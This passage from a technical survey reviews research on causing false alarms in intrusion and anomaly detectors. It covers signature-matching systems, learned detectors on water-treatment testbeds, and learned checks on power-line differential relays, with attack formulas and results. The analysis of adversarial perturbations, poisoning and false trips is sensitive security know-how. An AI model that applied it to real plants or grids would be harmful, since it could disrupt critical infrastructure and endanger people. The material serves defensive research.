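Even the TCP result depends on the tool sending its packets without first opening a connection. Chandler and Wick (2023), in *Synthesizing Intrusion Detection System Test Data from Open-Source Attack Signatures*, used a tool that does supply the surrounding connection. They tried it on Suricata, a newer detector that uses almost the same kind of rules, and triggered alarms for 6,145 of 6,689 rules, or about 92%. That total excludes rules with features the tool could not handle. Their purpose was to test detectors and deceive intruders, but the packets would work equally well for squealing.

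To open a TCP connection, the sender must receive a reply, and the reply to a forged address goes to somebody else. Connection tracking therefore makes it much harder to cast blame on others over TCP, and it stops the crudest floods. An attacker can still cause false alarms by using a real address, perhaps that of a machine taken over earlier, and sending harmless text that matches a signature.

Another partial defense is to check which services the target runs. Net Prowler, a commercial detector that Mutz and colleagues also tested, scanned the machines on its network and switched off signatures for services they did not offer. The researchers disabled this feature in their experiments, so they did not measure its benefit. It would remove alarms about attacks that could not succeed, but a harmless packet would still trigger an alarm if sent to a machine that offers the service.

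Cisco still warns about Stick and Snot where rules do not check for an established connection, in *State-Related TCP Exploits*, part of its current firewall manual. The firewall can also raise an alert for every TCP packet that belongs to no connection, but Cisco advises against this in normal use because the alerts would quickly overload the system.

### Availability attacks on detectors that learn

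An attacker can also target the data that a machine-learning detector learns from. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, sort attacks on learning systems partly by whether they tamper with training. Causative attacks change the training data, while exploratory attacks exploit mistakes that the trained model already makes.

They also sort attacks by type of harm. An integrity attack makes the system miss something harmful. An availability attack causes so many errors, usually false alarms, that the system or whatever it protects becomes unusable. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of attack.

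| | Integrity attack | Availability attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Before a spam campaign, the attacker sends innocent messages that use the same words, and the filter learns to accept them | A machine acts as if infected and then imitates legitimate requests, and the defence learns to block those requests |
| **Exploratory** | A spammer replaces common spam words with rarer synonyms | An attacker sends intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate computer, and the defence blocks that computer |

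Barreno and colleagues also distinguish attacks aimed at particular inputs from attacks on a broad range of them, which makes eight classes in all. The causative availability example comes from published work by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a system that automatically generates signatures for computer worms. The example below it in the table is hypothetical.

Squealing is an exploratory availability attack, although the detector it targets does not learn. Deleting the summer records in the turbine illustration would be a causative availability attack. In both cases "availability" can refer to the detector, which staff may stop using, or to the service behind it, which false alarms can stop if the detector is able to block traffic or trip a machine.

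In 2010 Barreno and colleagues found that exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system were uncommon. They suspected that an attacker who wanted to disrupt a service but had no control over training would find easier ways to do it. The same doubt applies to plants, but it is weaker when the attacker can reach only the sensor data or wants staff to lose trust in the detector.

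Researchers have since shown that the attack is technically possible. In *MANDA* (2021), Wang, Chen and colleagues studied adversarial perturbations, small changes to a model's input computed to make the model give the wrong answer. An attacker might slightly alter the length of a packet or the time between packets. They mostly discuss malicious traffic that passes as benign, but in their experiments they also altered benign traffic so that a learned network detector classified it as malicious. They assumed the attacker knows the whole model, which is the most favourable case for the attack. Other researchers have made learned detectors on water-treatment testbeds classify normal readings as abnormal.

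Wang and colleagues proposed a second detector to catch the altered inputs before they reach the first. At its best, it caught 98.4% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered inputs. On Blakely's schedule of 2,880 decisions a day, that would be 144 wrongly flagged inputs a day, so the defence could cause a false-alarm problem of its own.

### Padding and alert caps in a 2026 audit

*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audits provenance-based detectors and shows what a flood can do to a detector and its queue of alerts. These detectors record how programs, files and network connections on a computer affect one another, and learn the normal pattern. The researchers used recordings of staged attacks on computers, not data from a plant or a live network.

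In one experiment, researchers added extra events to the recording of an attack, a technique called padding. The simulated attacker knew which programs the attack had used but could not see the detector's scores. The detector consisted of ten trained models and raised an alert when at least four agreed. On one machine's recording, adding 5,000 events for each of two attack campaigns raised the average number of false alarms from 36 to 3,447, or roughly one new false alarm for every three events added.

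The padding could have this effect without hiding the attack. It could even make the detector look better in a test that counts only detected attacks, because some of the added events involved programs that the attack had used. An alert on one of those programs counted as a detection, even though the padding might have caused it.

No analyst could read thousands of alerts, so an obvious remedy is to cap them. Moon and colleagues tested a cap that discarded all alerts beyond ten in any 24 hours. On a different recording, the detector produced 2 correct alerts and 22 false ones without the cap. With it, 17 false alerts got through and both correct ones were lost, because earlier alerts had already filled the queue. Nobody had induced these false alarms. A cap of twenty let both correct alerts through.

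The two lost alerts came from a single episode, so they show that a cap can push out a real alert but not how often this happens. In a separate test, whose plan was fixed in advance, a cap of ten kept alerts for both attack campaigns and a cap of five kept alerts for neither. The run with the smaller cap also used stricter alarm thresholds, which missed one of the campaigns before the cap took effect.

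The researchers did not test filling the queue with padding before an attack starts. Their results suggest that this could work, because the cap admitted alerts from earlier periods first and ordinary noise was enough to fill ten places. Raising the cap to twenty would give little protection against an attacker who can produce thousands of false alarms.

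## Water-treatment testbeds: making a learned detector call normal operation abnormal

Small changes to a plant's sensor readings can make a learned detector call normal operation abnormal. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, using recordings from two working testbeds in Singapore. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a scaled-down six-stage plant that purifies about five gallons of water a minute. Water Distribution (WADI) moves water into raised reservoirs and then to consumer tanks. The researchers altered only the recordings, so nothing tripped and no operator had to respond.

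### The detector and the assumed attacker

The detector is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence in order and carries information forward from earlier steps. The researchers trained it on seven days of normal operation at SWaT and fourteen at WADI. At SWaT, it uses the last 12 seconds of data to predict the next value of every sensor, valve and pump. The researchers then applied CUSUM to the prediction errors. They set the threshold for each sensor at the lowest peak that marked an attack in recorded data, which favours catching attacks over avoiding false alarms.

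SWaT also has a rule checker, which raises a separate alarm when readings break any of 23 fixed rules about how they should relate to each other. Under one rule, the inlet valve must be open 12 seconds after the level in the first tank falls to 500 millimetres. WADI had no rule checker.

The assumed attacker is an insider who can alter data passing between sensors and controllers and knows everything about the neural network, including its learned weights. The attacker knows nothing about the rule checker except whether it accepts a given set of readings. An outsider would first have to steal the network or train a close copy of it.

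### Two opposite aims

Let x be the recent readings, f(x) the network's prediction from them, y the value that actually follows, and e the noise the attacker adds. To cause a false alarm, the attacker looks for the smallest e for which

‖f(x + e) − y‖ ≥ T and ‖e‖ ≤ b

The double bars mean the overall size of what is between them. T is the prediction error at which the detector treats the plant as abnormal, and b is the largest change the attacker will risk. The attacker wants a change that is small enough to escape notice but still makes the prediction badly wrong. Jia and colleagues say the purpose is to reduce confidence in the detector.

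To hide an attack that is already under way, the attacker reverses the first condition:

‖f(x + e) − y‖ < T and ‖e‖ ≤ b

For each input, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering it would make the prediction worse. Moving every input by a fixed amount in that direction enlarges the error, and moving them the other way should shrink it. The researchers tried noise of 1% and 10% on the sensors. Valves and pumps have only a few possible states, so noise there means reporting a different state, such as showing a stopped pump as running.

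The formula covers one prediction at a time, but CUSUM responds to errors that persist, so the researchers computed new noise for every record. Processing four days of SWaT data took four to six hours on a laptop, so the computation would probably be fast enough for a live attack.

### False alarms in the results

The detector's accuracy at SWaT, the share of all records it classified correctly, fell from 89% to 29%. The researchers enlarged the error on normal records and tried to shrink it on attack records, so the drop combines false alarms and missed attacks.

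Precision and recall help to separate them. Precision is the share of flagged records that are truly abnormal, and recall is the share of abnormal records that the detector flags. Jia and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate, but it can be worked out from their other figures. If a is the share of records that are truly abnormal, then

1 − accuracy = a × [recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision + (1 − recall)]

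The first term in the brackets counts false alarms and the second counts missed attacks. With 10% noise on the SWaT sensors and false states for valves and pumps, precision was 0.12, recall 0.84 and accuracy 0.288. The bracketed terms are 6.16 + 0.16, so *a* is about 0.113. False alarms were therefore 0.113 × 6.16, or about 69% of all records. Since about 89% of all records were normal, the detector wrongly flagged about 78% of normal records (69 ÷ 89). The last column below applies the same calculation to every row.

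| Testbed and noise | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Normal records flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, none | 0.96 | 0.86 | 89% | 5% |
| SWaT, sensors 1% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 52% | 49% |
| SWaT, sensors 10% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 49% | 73% |
| SWaT, sensors 1%, valves and pumps | 0.52 | 0.50 | 52% | 46% |
| SWaT, sensors 10%, valves and pumps | 0.12 | 0.84 | 29% | 78% |
| WADI, none | 0.62 | 0.70 | 71% | 28% |
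| WADI, sensors 1% | 0.43 | 0.65 | 53% | 55% |
| WADI, sensors 10% | 0.42 | 0.67 | 50% | 62% |
| WADI, sensors 1%, valves and pumps | 0.34 | 0.96 | 33% | about 100% |
| WADI, sensors 10%, valves and pumps | 0.33 | 0.95 | 32% | about 100% |

The lowest accuracy at each testbed came almost entirely from false alarms. At SWaT, recall in that case was 0.84, close to the 0.86 without noise. At WADI, false valve and pump states made the detector flag nearly everything, which raised recall to about 0.95, so the attempt to hide attacks failed. Jia and colleagues nevertheless present their work mainly as a way to hide attacks.

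The rows with 1% noise on the sensors are more relevant to an attacker who wants staff to lose trust in the detector. At SWaT, this noise raised the share of normal records flagged as abnormal from 5% to 49%. An operator checking the alarms probably would not notice that a level reading was wrong by 1%, though they could discover that a pump shown as running was stopped.

These percentages are rough. Noise can change whether a record counts as abnormal, so the researchers relabeled the records for each row. The scores imply that 60% of SWaT records were abnormal before they added noise and only 11% in the row with the most noise. The share of all records flagged doesn't depend on those labels, and it rose from about 54% to 79% at SWaT and from 44% to 99% at WADI, so the increase is real.

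A bigger problem is that these detectors raised too many false alarms for any control room to use, even before the attack. At one record a second, flagging 5% of normal records produces more than 4,000 false flags a day, and WADI's 28% produces about 24,000. A plant would have to raise the thresholds considerably, and an attacker would then need to add more noise, though the experiment does not show how much more.

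It also does not show how the plant would respond. The assumed attacker alters data before it reaches the controllers, so on a live plant the noise might cause a real disturbance and a genuine alarm, as the false tank level did in the demonstration by Urbina and colleagues. Jia and colleagues leave the effect on a running system to future work.

### Rule checkers and classifiers trained on noise

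The rule checker at SWaT caught 88% of the perturbed data, and accuracy recovered to 86%. Of these detections, 71% involved a single rule linking a chemical sensor to two pumps. The researchers then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidate solutions and keeps the best, to find valve and pump states that broke no rule, and accuracy fell again to 40%. By the same calculation as before, the detector flagged about 66% of normal records while the rule checker raised no alarm.

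For an attacker who wants a false alarm, the 88% that the rule checker caught would not be failures, because a broken rule also raises an alarm. The genetic algorithm might still be useful to an attacker who hopes staff will bypass the learned detector. If that detector keeps firing while the fixed rules find nothing wrong, staff could reasonably conclude that it is faulty.

The researchers also tried to defend the detector by training two separate classifiers, a small neural network and a random forest (a collection of decision trees), to tell perturbed records from original ones. They did not retrain the detector itself. Both classifiers were at least 99% accurate when the noise resembled what they had trained on. But at SWaT, classifiers trained on 10% sensor noise did no better than chance on 1% noise. Training on 1% noise worked better, and at WADI the random forest did well on every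 combination of training and test noise.

Such a classifier could help operators, because a warning that someone has altered the data calls for a different response from a warning that the plant is in trouble. But it would add its own false alarms, as would the second detector that Wang and colleagues proposed.

### Why raising an alarm takes less than hiding an attack

The readings in a water plant depend on each other. A tank's level should rise when more water flows in than out, and a flow meter should read zero when its pump is off. A detector that has learned these relations compares many readings at once.

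Suppose the detector checks m relations and gets the residuals r₁ to rₘ, each with its own threshold. An attacker must keep every residual below its threshold to hide an attack, but needs to push only one above its threshold to raise an alarm. For example, an attacker who falsifies a tank level to hide an overflow may also have to falsify the flow meters, the pump states and the level in the next tank, while falsifying one flow meter can be enough to raise an alarm.

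Overshooting probably adds to this difference. It does no harm to an attacker who wants a larger error, but one who wants a smaller error has to stop near zero, and a large fixed step may go past zero and create a new error in the opposite direction. This may be why false valve and pump states, which allow only large steps, raised recall at WADI when the researchers were trying to lower it.

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) also found this difference, by accident, in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, while studying ways to hide attacks from autoencoders. They used data from WADI and from a simulated water-distribution network. In one method, replay, the attacker substitutes readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier, normal day. The table gives the share of attack records that the detector still flagged.

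| What the attacker replaces | Simulated network (43 readings) | WADI (82 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 68% |
| 10 readings | 78% | 65% |
| 20 readings | 93% | 87% |
| 30 readings | 83% | 89% |
| All readings | 0% | 7% |
| Readings from one controller | 36% | 64% |

Replaying all the readings hid the attacks almost completely, because the detector received only normal data. Replaying about half of the readings or fewer often made the detector fire more than if the attacker had done nothing. The replayed values were normal by themselves but did not fit the live values around them.

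### Limits of the argument

The replay experiment does not directly measure false alarms, because Erba and colleagues counted alarms only during real attacks. Mixing old and live readings would probably set off the detector during normal operation too, but if the plant runs steadily, the old readings might match the live ones closely enough to cause no alarm.

Partial replay also lowered the number of alarms in some cases. At WADI, replaying ten or fewer readings did this. The researchers had chosen the readings that did most to hide each attack, so replacing them probably removed more of the disturbance than it added. In the simulated network, replaying the readings from one controller also lowered the number of alarms.

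Whether one broken relation is enough depends on how the detector combines its errors. The detector that Erba and colleagues attacked squares the error on each reading and takes the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it watches 80 readings scaled from 0 to 1, that the average squared error is normally 0.004, and that the threshold is 0.01. If only one reading is false, its squared error must exceed

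(80 × 0.01) − (79 × 0.004) = 0.484

so the reading has to be wrong by about 0.7, or 70% of its full range. A detector that looks only at the largest error, with a threshold of 0.2, would fire at less than a third of that. The detector in the experiment also averages over time, 60 seconds in the case of WADI, so a brief error might not trigger it.

A detector may also fail to check the relation that the attacker breaks. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tested four detectors that do not use deep learning. One mines rules from past data, including rules about what should happen after an event such as a valve opening. On the simulated water network, it normally flagged 47% of attack records. This fell to about 1% when the researchers replaced 4 of the 43 readings with constant average values, even though the altered readings did not fit the others. When they held all the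 readings constant, no events appeared to happen, so the detector had no event rules to check.

Another of the four, a support vector machine (a classifier that draws a boundary between two kinds of data), compared three sensors with each other and over time. Constant values and random noise hid nothing from it. The difference in difficulty between raising and hiding an alarm is therefore largest for detectors that check many relations, which a plant would otherwise prefer.

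The size of the change can also matter. In the same tests, Erba and Tippenhauer replaced a pressure sensor's signal with random noise that had the same average and spread. A detector that predicts each reading from the last twenty then flagged slightly more attack records, 31% instead of 28%. When they reduced the spread by a fifth, it flagged only 5%, so an attacker who wanted to cause alarms but underestimated the spread by that much would have reduced them instead.

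An attacker can sometimes hide an attack by controlling only a few sensors. In one test, Erba and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the detector completely and could choose which four of WADI's 82 readings to alter. That attacker reduced the share of attack records flagged from 68% to 12%, but needed the detector's thresholds and a way to test each change against it. The replay attacker knew nothing about the detector and still increased the alarms unintentionally. Knowledge of the detector seems to matter more than the number of sensors controlled, and an attacker who only wants to cause an alarm needs little of that knowledge.

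### Why researchers mostly studied missed attacks

Researchers generally assume that an attacker wants to damage the process and stay hidden. Jia and colleagues note that attacks on learned models in other fields usually aim for something like a false alarm, but say that in an industrial plant a missed attack can have serious consequences. The available recordings also encourage a focus on missed attacks. They contain labelled attacks, so the natural way to score a detector is by how many it catches, and none of them shows how staff respond to false alarms.

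Even critics of the field have mainly counted missed attacks. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) trained detectors on examples of some types of attack and tested them on others. For some of the types left out of training, the detectors caught as few as 3.2% of attacks. The paper mentions only briefly that detectors trained on normal data alone tend to raise more false alarms.

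Work on retraining follows the same pattern. A plant's normal behaviour drifts as equipment ages, so its engineers may retrain a detector regularly on recent data. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied an attacker who controls one sensor and gradually shifts its readings so that the retrained detector accepts a later attack as normal. In simulations of seven SWaT attacks, their simpler method hid all seven from a detector that examined two readings at a time, and six from detectors that examined longer sequences.

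Kravchik and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the retrained detector missed the attack and raised no false alarms on normal data. Sometimes the false data made the detector flag clean readings. They called such a detector "over-poisoned", and their program added clean data until the alarms stopped. An attacker who wanted false alarms would have stopped before adding the clean data. The researchers do not report how often the program had to add it, so their results cannot show how easy it would be to cause false alarms deliberately.

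Their defences also focus on missed attacks, and they make false alarms easier to cause on purpose. Halving the detection threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 made poisoning harder and defeated many attempts, but a lower threshold is easier to exceed deliberately. Running two detectors and accepting an alarm from either one also helped. In one test on artificial signals, the attacker then needed 62 poisoned sequences, compared with 5 or 8 against one detector. However, the second detector also gives an attacker another way to trigger a false alarm. The researchers checked that the lower threshold caused no false alarms on the SWaT data, but did not consider someone trying to cause them.

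Retraining may create another weakness, which nobody seems to have tested. Kravchik and colleagues assumed that the plant retrains only on data that raised no alarm, which is a sensible way to keep attacks out of the training data. But if an attacker induces false alarms whenever the plant runs in some unusual but healthy way, this rule will exclude those readings. The detector would then never learn that this kind of operation is normal and might keep raising false alarms after the attacker has left.

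None of these experiments measured the smallest change that sets off a detector running at a usable false-alarm rate, or how many sensors an attacker must control to make that change. They also counted flagged records, not separate alarms. Erba and colleagues came closest to operating conditions when they ran a detector live at WADI. In seven hours of normal operation, it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each, a rate of about seven a day. They then used the live system to test ways of hiding attacks, so they did not measure how many more false alarms an attacker could have caused.

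### Setting thresholds on a real plant

Blakely's October 2026 comparison of eleven detectors fixes the false-alarm rate in advance. It uses a simulated chemical plant and a real sodium test loop with 143 channels of data. Blakely wrote nine disturbances, including drifting sensors, false set-points and replayed readings, into recordings of undisturbed operation. The disturbances came from an analysis of the sodium loop by the system-theoretic method that underlies STPA-Sec, and seven of them could run on both processes.

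Blakely aimed to measure detection, but the results are also relevant to induced false alarms. The sodium loop was not under attack when the recordings were made, so a detector that flagged falsified sensor data was raising an alarm about a process with nothing wrong. A high detection rate therefore also means that false data easily sets off the detector. This does not hold for disturbances that change a command, because those would have real effects on a live plant.

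The table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each kind flagged when the disturbances were moderate and the false-positive rate was 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day.

| Disturbance | Neural, simulator | Neural, sodium loop | Older statistical, simulator | Older statistical, sodium loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
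| Unstable control loop | 90% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Loss of sensor precision | 79% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Oscillating flow | 34% | 1% | 100% | 6% |
| Replayed readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At this severity the false values stayed within each channel's limits, so a simple high or low alarm would not have gone off. The best of the older statistical methods still flagged every reading affected by sensor drift. An attacker could therefore trigger such a detector with plausible values, even though engineers had set it to allow only three false alarms a day. The neural detectors would have been harder to trigger on the sodium loop, but only because they missed most of the disturbances.

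The replay results also qualify the finding by Erba and colleagues. No kind of detector flagged replayed readings on either process. Both processes ran almost entirely at steady state, where an earlier stretch of data may closely resemble the present one. The pattern an attacker has to break also depends on the detector. One of Blakely's eleven detectors measures how quickly readings change, and it could not distinguish a constant offset on the sodium loop from normal data.

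Blakely found that how often a detector fires on disturbed readings does not carry over from the simulator to the real loop. The false-alarm rate was the same on both processes by design, because Blakely chose each detector's operating point separately from each process's own data. An engineer who does the same at a plant will know roughly how many false alarms to expect, but cannot use the simulator to predict how many disturbed readings the detector will catch at that setting. The simulator is somewhat more useful for choosing between detectors, although about 22% of the pairs Blakely compared changed order between the two processes.

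This makes it hard to choose a threshold. An engineer who finds that a detector catches little on the real plant may lower its threshold, which causes more ordinary false alarms and makes it easier for an attacker to induce others. Copying a threshold from the simulator could be worse, because it might not give the intended false-alarm rate. Blakely did not test that.

The rate of three false alarms a day may also be optimistic. Blakely set the thresholds on the detectors' training data and did not test the detectors on later data. About 96% of the labelled segments in the sodium loop's record were steady operation, with no start-ups or shutdowns. A detector trained on such a record could easily mistake a normal start-up for a fault. Every nuisance trip leads to a restart, so one induced false alarm might be followed by several more that the attacker did not have to cause.

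## Power-line relays: a learned check that lets a false trip through

Researchers have proposed using learned models to prevent false trips of line current differential relays, which disconnect a power line when the currents at its two ends do not match. An attacker who falsifies the measurement of one of those currents can make a healthy line trip. The learned check is meant to catch the falsified data first, so the attacker would have to deceive both the relay and the check. So far, researchers have tested this only in simulation.

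### Comparing the current at both ends

On a healthy power line, nearly all the current that enters at one end leaves at the other. A fault, such as a short circuit through a fallen tree, gives the current another way out, so the currents at the two ends no longer match. A relay at each end measures the current there, receives the other end's measurement over a communication link, and compares the two.

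Call the local current i₁ and the remote current i₂, and count each as positive when it flows into the line. The relay calculates two quantities:

differential current = |i₁ + i₂|

restraining current = |i₁| + |i₂|

The relay trips when the differential current reaches a level that rises with the restraining current. The level rises because measurement errors tend to be larger when more current flows. Saber, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Detection in Differential Relays*, simulated a relay with the following settings, in amperes, where R is the restraining current:

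trip level = 50 + 0.2 × R, if R is at most 585

trip level = 167 + 0.4 × (R − 585), if R is more than 585

The currents in this table are invented, but the trip levels follow from those settings.

| Situation | Local | Remote, as received | Differential | Restraining | Trip level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy line | 200 | −200 | 0 | 400 | 130 | No trip |
| Healthy line, remote reading 10% low | 200 | −180 | 20 | 380 | 126 | No trip |
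| Real fault, current flows in from both ends | 300 | 250 | 550 | 550 | 160 | Trip |
| Healthy line, remote reading reversed | 200 | 200 | 400 | 400 | 130 | Trip |

The last line is healthy, but the relay's formula gives the same answer as it would for a fault. A smaller error would also trip the relay. With 200 amperes flowing, it trips if the remote reading falls below about 46% of its true value or rises above about 181%. It also trips if the reading has the right size but is about 38 degrees out of phase. At 60 hertz, that is a timing error of less than two milliseconds, so an attacker could disturb the relay's timing instead of changing the readings.

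The local measurement reaches the relay through copper wires and is hard to alter, but the remote measurement has to travel the length of the line. The relay manufacturer SEL explains that older analogue schemes worked only on very short lines because the signal weakened along the wire, and that digital links over microwave and optical fibre made the schemes practical on longer lines. Those links also gave attackers a way to interfere with the remote measurement. Ameli (2019), in *Development of a Cyber-Resilient Line Current Differential Relay*, studied how false data injected on the link could trip lines. Another paper, *Vulnerabilities of Line Current Differential Relays to Cyber-Attacks*, showed in simulations that coordinated attacks on several relays could make a grid's voltage collapse.

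### A check between the relay and the breaker

The learned check runs only after the relay has found a reason to trip. Saber and colleagues describe the logic as follows:

1. The relay compares the two currents. If they do not meet the trip condition, the check stays inactive.
2. If they do, a learned model examines the readings from a few milliseconds before and after that moment.
3. If the model classifies the readings as falsified, it raises an alarm and blocks the trip.
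4. If the model classifies them as a real fault, the relay trips the line.

The check can therefore only block trips. It doesn't help against an attacker who alters the remote reading to hide a real fault, because the relay never meets the first condition. *Unmasking Covert Intrusions* (2024) proposes a separate scheme for that attack, which looks for a mismatch between the two ends of the line while the relay is inactive and then uses a neural network to confirm that the line has a fault.

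Ameli, Ayad and colleagues (2020) proposed one of the first learned checks for these relays. Khaw, Jahromi and colleagues (2020) tested an autoencoder on a simulated 500-kilovolt line in *A Deep Learning-Based Cyberattack Detection System for Transmission Protective Relays*. Unusually for an anomaly detector, it was trained on tens of thousands of simulated faults, so it should treat a real fault as normal and flag a crude forgery.

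The detector has one mode that only raises an alarm and another that blocks the trip. It caught every attack that used random false currents or altered the settings of the current sensors, and raised no false alarms in those tests. It was less reliable against replayed recordings of earlier faults, catching between 82% and 91% of them for differential relays, depending on the type of fault. It missed replays that were perfectly synchronised with the live signal, because the readings were essentially those of a real fault. The detector also needed at least 29 milliseconds to reach a result, which may be longer than a commercial relay takes to trip.

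*Anomaly-Based Detection of Cyberattacks on Line Current Differential Relays* (2022) describes a check that avoids the vulnerable data by using only local current. The check is an isolation forest, a collection of trees that split data at random and flag a point as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. If someone falsifies the remote reading of a healthy line, the local current still looks normal, so the check does not confirm a fault.

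This approach gives up part of the advantage of differential relays. They compare the current at both ends of a line because local current often cannot show whether a fault is on that line or a neighbouring one. An attacker could therefore wait until a fault on a neighbouring line disturbs the local current, then falsify the remote reading. Abdelsamie's 2024 thesis, *Developing Cyber-Immune Line Current Differential Relays*, calls this a sympathetic-tripping attack and notes that it is harder to detect.

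*Cyber-Immune Line Current Differential Relays* (2024) addresses this problem with a deep neural network trained to tell authentic readings from manipulated ones, using all the measurements available to the relay. *A Deep Learning-Based Cyberattack Detection Method for Transmission Line Differential Relays* (Elgamal, Eladl and colleagues, 2025) returns to local measurements but includes nearby faults in the training data. Its network was almost 100% accurate, or 99.37% with the worst measurement noise tested. The four schemes in Abdelsamie's thesis were between 97.13% and 100% accurate.

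These results are very good, but the simulated attackers tried only to trip the relay and did not account for the check. Abdelsamie, publishing as Saber, then led the work on attackers who take the check into account.

### Attacking the relay and the check together

Saber and colleagues simulated a microgrid, a small network that can run separately from the main grid. Its generators supply power through electronic converters called inverters. In the simulation, the inverters limit the current during a fault to 1.5 times its rated value. The attacks targeted the relay at one end of one line.

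The researchers generated 25,560 real faults, varying the type, location, timing and electrical resistance. They also generated 23,040 attacks in which false remote readings tripped the relay while the line was healthy. Each sample covered four cycles of the alternating current, or about 67 milliseconds. The researchers trained four kinds of neural network on 80% of the samples and tested them on the rest. All four accurately distinguished faults from these ordinary attacks.

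The researchers then assumed a much stronger attacker, who can read and alter everything on the communication link, knows the relay's trip rule, and has the learned model or enough information to copy it. This attacker cannot change the local readings or cause a physical fault.

The attack succeeds only if the altered readings still make the relay trip and the model classifies them as a real fault. This is harder than deceiving the model alone, because a change that makes the data look more like a fault might also bring the two currents closer together, and then the relay would not trip.

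The attack starts from false readings that already trip the relay and adds an adversarial perturbation. With x for the readings, one step is

x′ = x + ε × a × sign(∇J)

Here J measures how wrong the model's answer is, and sign(∇J) gives the direction to move each reading, as in the attack on the water testbeds. The value a is the largest reading in the sample, ignoring sign, and ε sets the step size. The procedure changes only the remote readings, trims any that go outside the sample's original range, and checks both conditions. The researchers set ε to 0.5 and allowed five steps.

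| Model | How it works | Altered attacks classified as real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | Plain layers of connected units | 99.74% |
| Long short-term memory network | Carries information forward through time | 50.1% |
| Convolutional network | Applies short filters along the readings | 35.3% |
| Residual network | Uses many layers, with shortcuts between them | 9.8% |

A separate count of the samples that the procedure altered successfully gives 97.24% for the perceptron, the type of model that recent papers on these relays had proposed. The figures for the other models are almost the same as those in the table.

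In this microgrid, the perceptron could not easily detect the attack from the local readings, even though they still came from a healthy line. The inverters limit fault current, and some of the simulated faults had a resistance of up to 100 ohms, so a real fault may change the local current only slightly. On a large transmission line, where a fault usually draws much more current, the local readings might reveal the attack more often, but Saber and colleagues did not test such a line.

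The paper describes the perturbations as small, but with ε at 0.5, a single step moves a remote reading by half of the largest value in the sample. With a smaller step of 0.3, the attack still succeeded against the perceptron 93.66% of the time. The size may not matter during the attack, because nobody inspects the readings in the few milliseconds before the trip. But a larger change would be easier for an engineer to spot in the recording afterwards, and perhaps for a simple plausibility test running alongside the model to catch.

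An attacker could probably do better than 9.8% against the residual network. The researchers used a fast, simple method and did not try the more elaborate ones they mention. Allowing 50 steps instead of five raised the perceptron's rate by 2.56 percentage points and left the other three rates unchanged, so extra steps of the same method do not help much. An attacker who can retry needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 9.8% chance, seven attempts would give about an even chance of at least one false trip, though each failure would raise an alarm.

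### Training the check on attacks

Saber and colleagues tried to repair the four models with adversarial training. They ran their attack procedure on the training data, labelled the samples that deceived the models as attacks, added them to the original data and trained each model for ten more rounds. The retrained models caught far more of the altered attacks and still recognised real faults accurately.

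The check also has to be quick. The relay takes 25 to 33 milliseconds, and the retrained models added 0.8 to 1.4 milliseconds. On a real-time simulator, the retrained perceptron detected an attack in under 2 milliseconds. That is much faster than Khaw and colleagues' older system, which took 29 milliseconds, but the two are not directly comparable because the older system ran outside the relay and had to collect its own readings.

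The evidence that retraining works is weaker than the evidence that the attack works, because the researchers trained and tested the models with the same attack method. On the water testbeds, classifiers trained on one size of noise sometimes did no better than chance on another size, and a relay's check could have the same problem. The results also don't show how the retrained models would perform against an attacker who studied them and designed new perturbations.

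Adversarial training might also make some real faults harder to recognise. The original model classified each added sample as a fault, and the new label teaches the model to block such readings. The simulated faults in the test came from the same line and range of conditions as those in training. The retrained model could now mistake a fault outside that range for an attack.

Khaw and colleagues list several conditions they had not tested, including short lines, sensors that distort at very high current, and different fault resistances. Every fault in their training data had zero resistance. Saber and colleagues covered a wide range of resistances, but their simulation left out lost packets, network delays and clocks that drift apart. Clock errors are particularly relevant because they can cause a false trip without an attacker.

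The success rates are also hard to apply because they assume the attacker has the model. The researchers call this a worst case, useful for finding out how bad the damage could be. They suggest that an approximate copy might be enough, but their attack procedure used the target model itself. Stealing the model may also require access that gives the attacker easier ways to open the breaker.

### How the two errors change places

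In the water testbeds, a false alarm could cause a nuisance trip if someone connected the detector to a trip mechanism. A false alarm from the relay's check blocks a trip instead.

| What has happened | How the check classifies it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real fault | Real fault | The line trips, as it should |
| Real fault | Falsified data (false alarm) | The check blocks a trip the line needs |
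| Healthy line, falsified data | Falsified data | The check blocks the trip, as it should |
| Healthy line, falsified data | Real fault (missed detection) | Nuisance trip |

In STPA-Sec, the nuisance trip would be an action that causes a hazard when given, and the blocked trip would be an action that causes a hazard when withheld. An analyst who assumes that false alarms reduce production and missed detections compromise safety would mix up the effects of the two errors here.

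The reversal also changes what an attacker can gain from a false alarm. Someone who wants a fault to keep damaging equipment could try to make the check reject the relay's correct decision to trip. Saber and colleagues did not test this, because they altered only attacks on a healthy line and left the readings from real faults unchanged.

Such an attacker may not even have to deceive the model. Suppose a real fault occurs and the attacker visibly tampers with the remote readings, while leaving them different enough to trip the relay. The check correctly detects the tampering and blocks the trip, because its logic doesn't allow for a fault and an attack at the same time. A check based only on local current would avoid this particular problem, because it tests for a fault rather than for tampering. Alternatively, the relay could discard the remote readings when it detects tampering and fall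 back on slower protection that needs only local measurements.

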